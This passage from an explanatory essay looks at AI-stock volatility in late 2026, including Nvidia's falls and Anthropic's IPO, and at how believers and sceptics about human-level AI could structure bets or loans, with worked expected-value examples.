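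Another large fall, on December 4, had different causes. News reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below the company's target, after customers responded coolly to GPT-6.2. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% that day. *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reports that Nvidia had delayed its quarterly accounts and disclosed a serious weakness in its financial controls. An investor could have correctly predicted every technical milestone that autumn and still lost money because of an election, a disappointing product launch or one company's accounting problems.

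The choice of share mattered as much as the forecast. On the day chipmakers fell 6.4%, Anthropic rose more than 4% to a new high. It had closed its first day of trading 17% above the offer price, while American indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Most American shares also rose during trading on December 4, according to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). The S&P 500 ended that day down 1.5%, so a fund tracking it lost about a fifth as much as Nvidia did.

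Two bad months are weak evidence about the next four years, so a bet on human-level AI by 2030 could still pay off. But someone who kept their emergency savings in chip shares and lost their job in November would have had to sell at the lower price.

### Bets and loans between people who disagree

Someone who expects human-level AI soon should in theory be able to profit by betting against someone who doesn't. But an ordinary bet works badly, because if the believer wins, everyone will be either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. The sceptic therefore has to pay first, which makes the bet a loan.

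Suppose a sceptic gives a believer $1,000 at the end of 2026, and the believer promises to pay back $3,000 at the end of 2036 if human-level AI has not arrived by then. The believer, who holds the short view, sees a 22.5% chance of having to pay and so expects to pay $675 on average. The sceptic, who holds the long view, sees an 84.5% chance of being paid and so expects to receive $2,535 on average. Ten-year government bonds would turn $1,000 into about $1,630, so both should consider this a good deal.

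The sceptic's main risk is default, because the believer wants the money in order to spend it and may not have $3,000 in 2036. If the sceptic thinks the chance of default is above 36%, the bonds are the better choice. The believer could set money aside as security, but then couldn't spend it. The two would also need to agree on what counts as human-level AI, which even industry leaders could not do after GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage avoided most of these difficulties by betting on ten specific tasks with a deadline in 2027, but neither can spend the other's money before the bet is settled.

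A bank loan may also be cheaper for someone who expects human-level AI soon. On a ten-year loan at 7%, they would repay $1,967 for each $1,000 borrowed, even if all the interest were left until the end. But they would have to repay the bank even if AI had taken their job.
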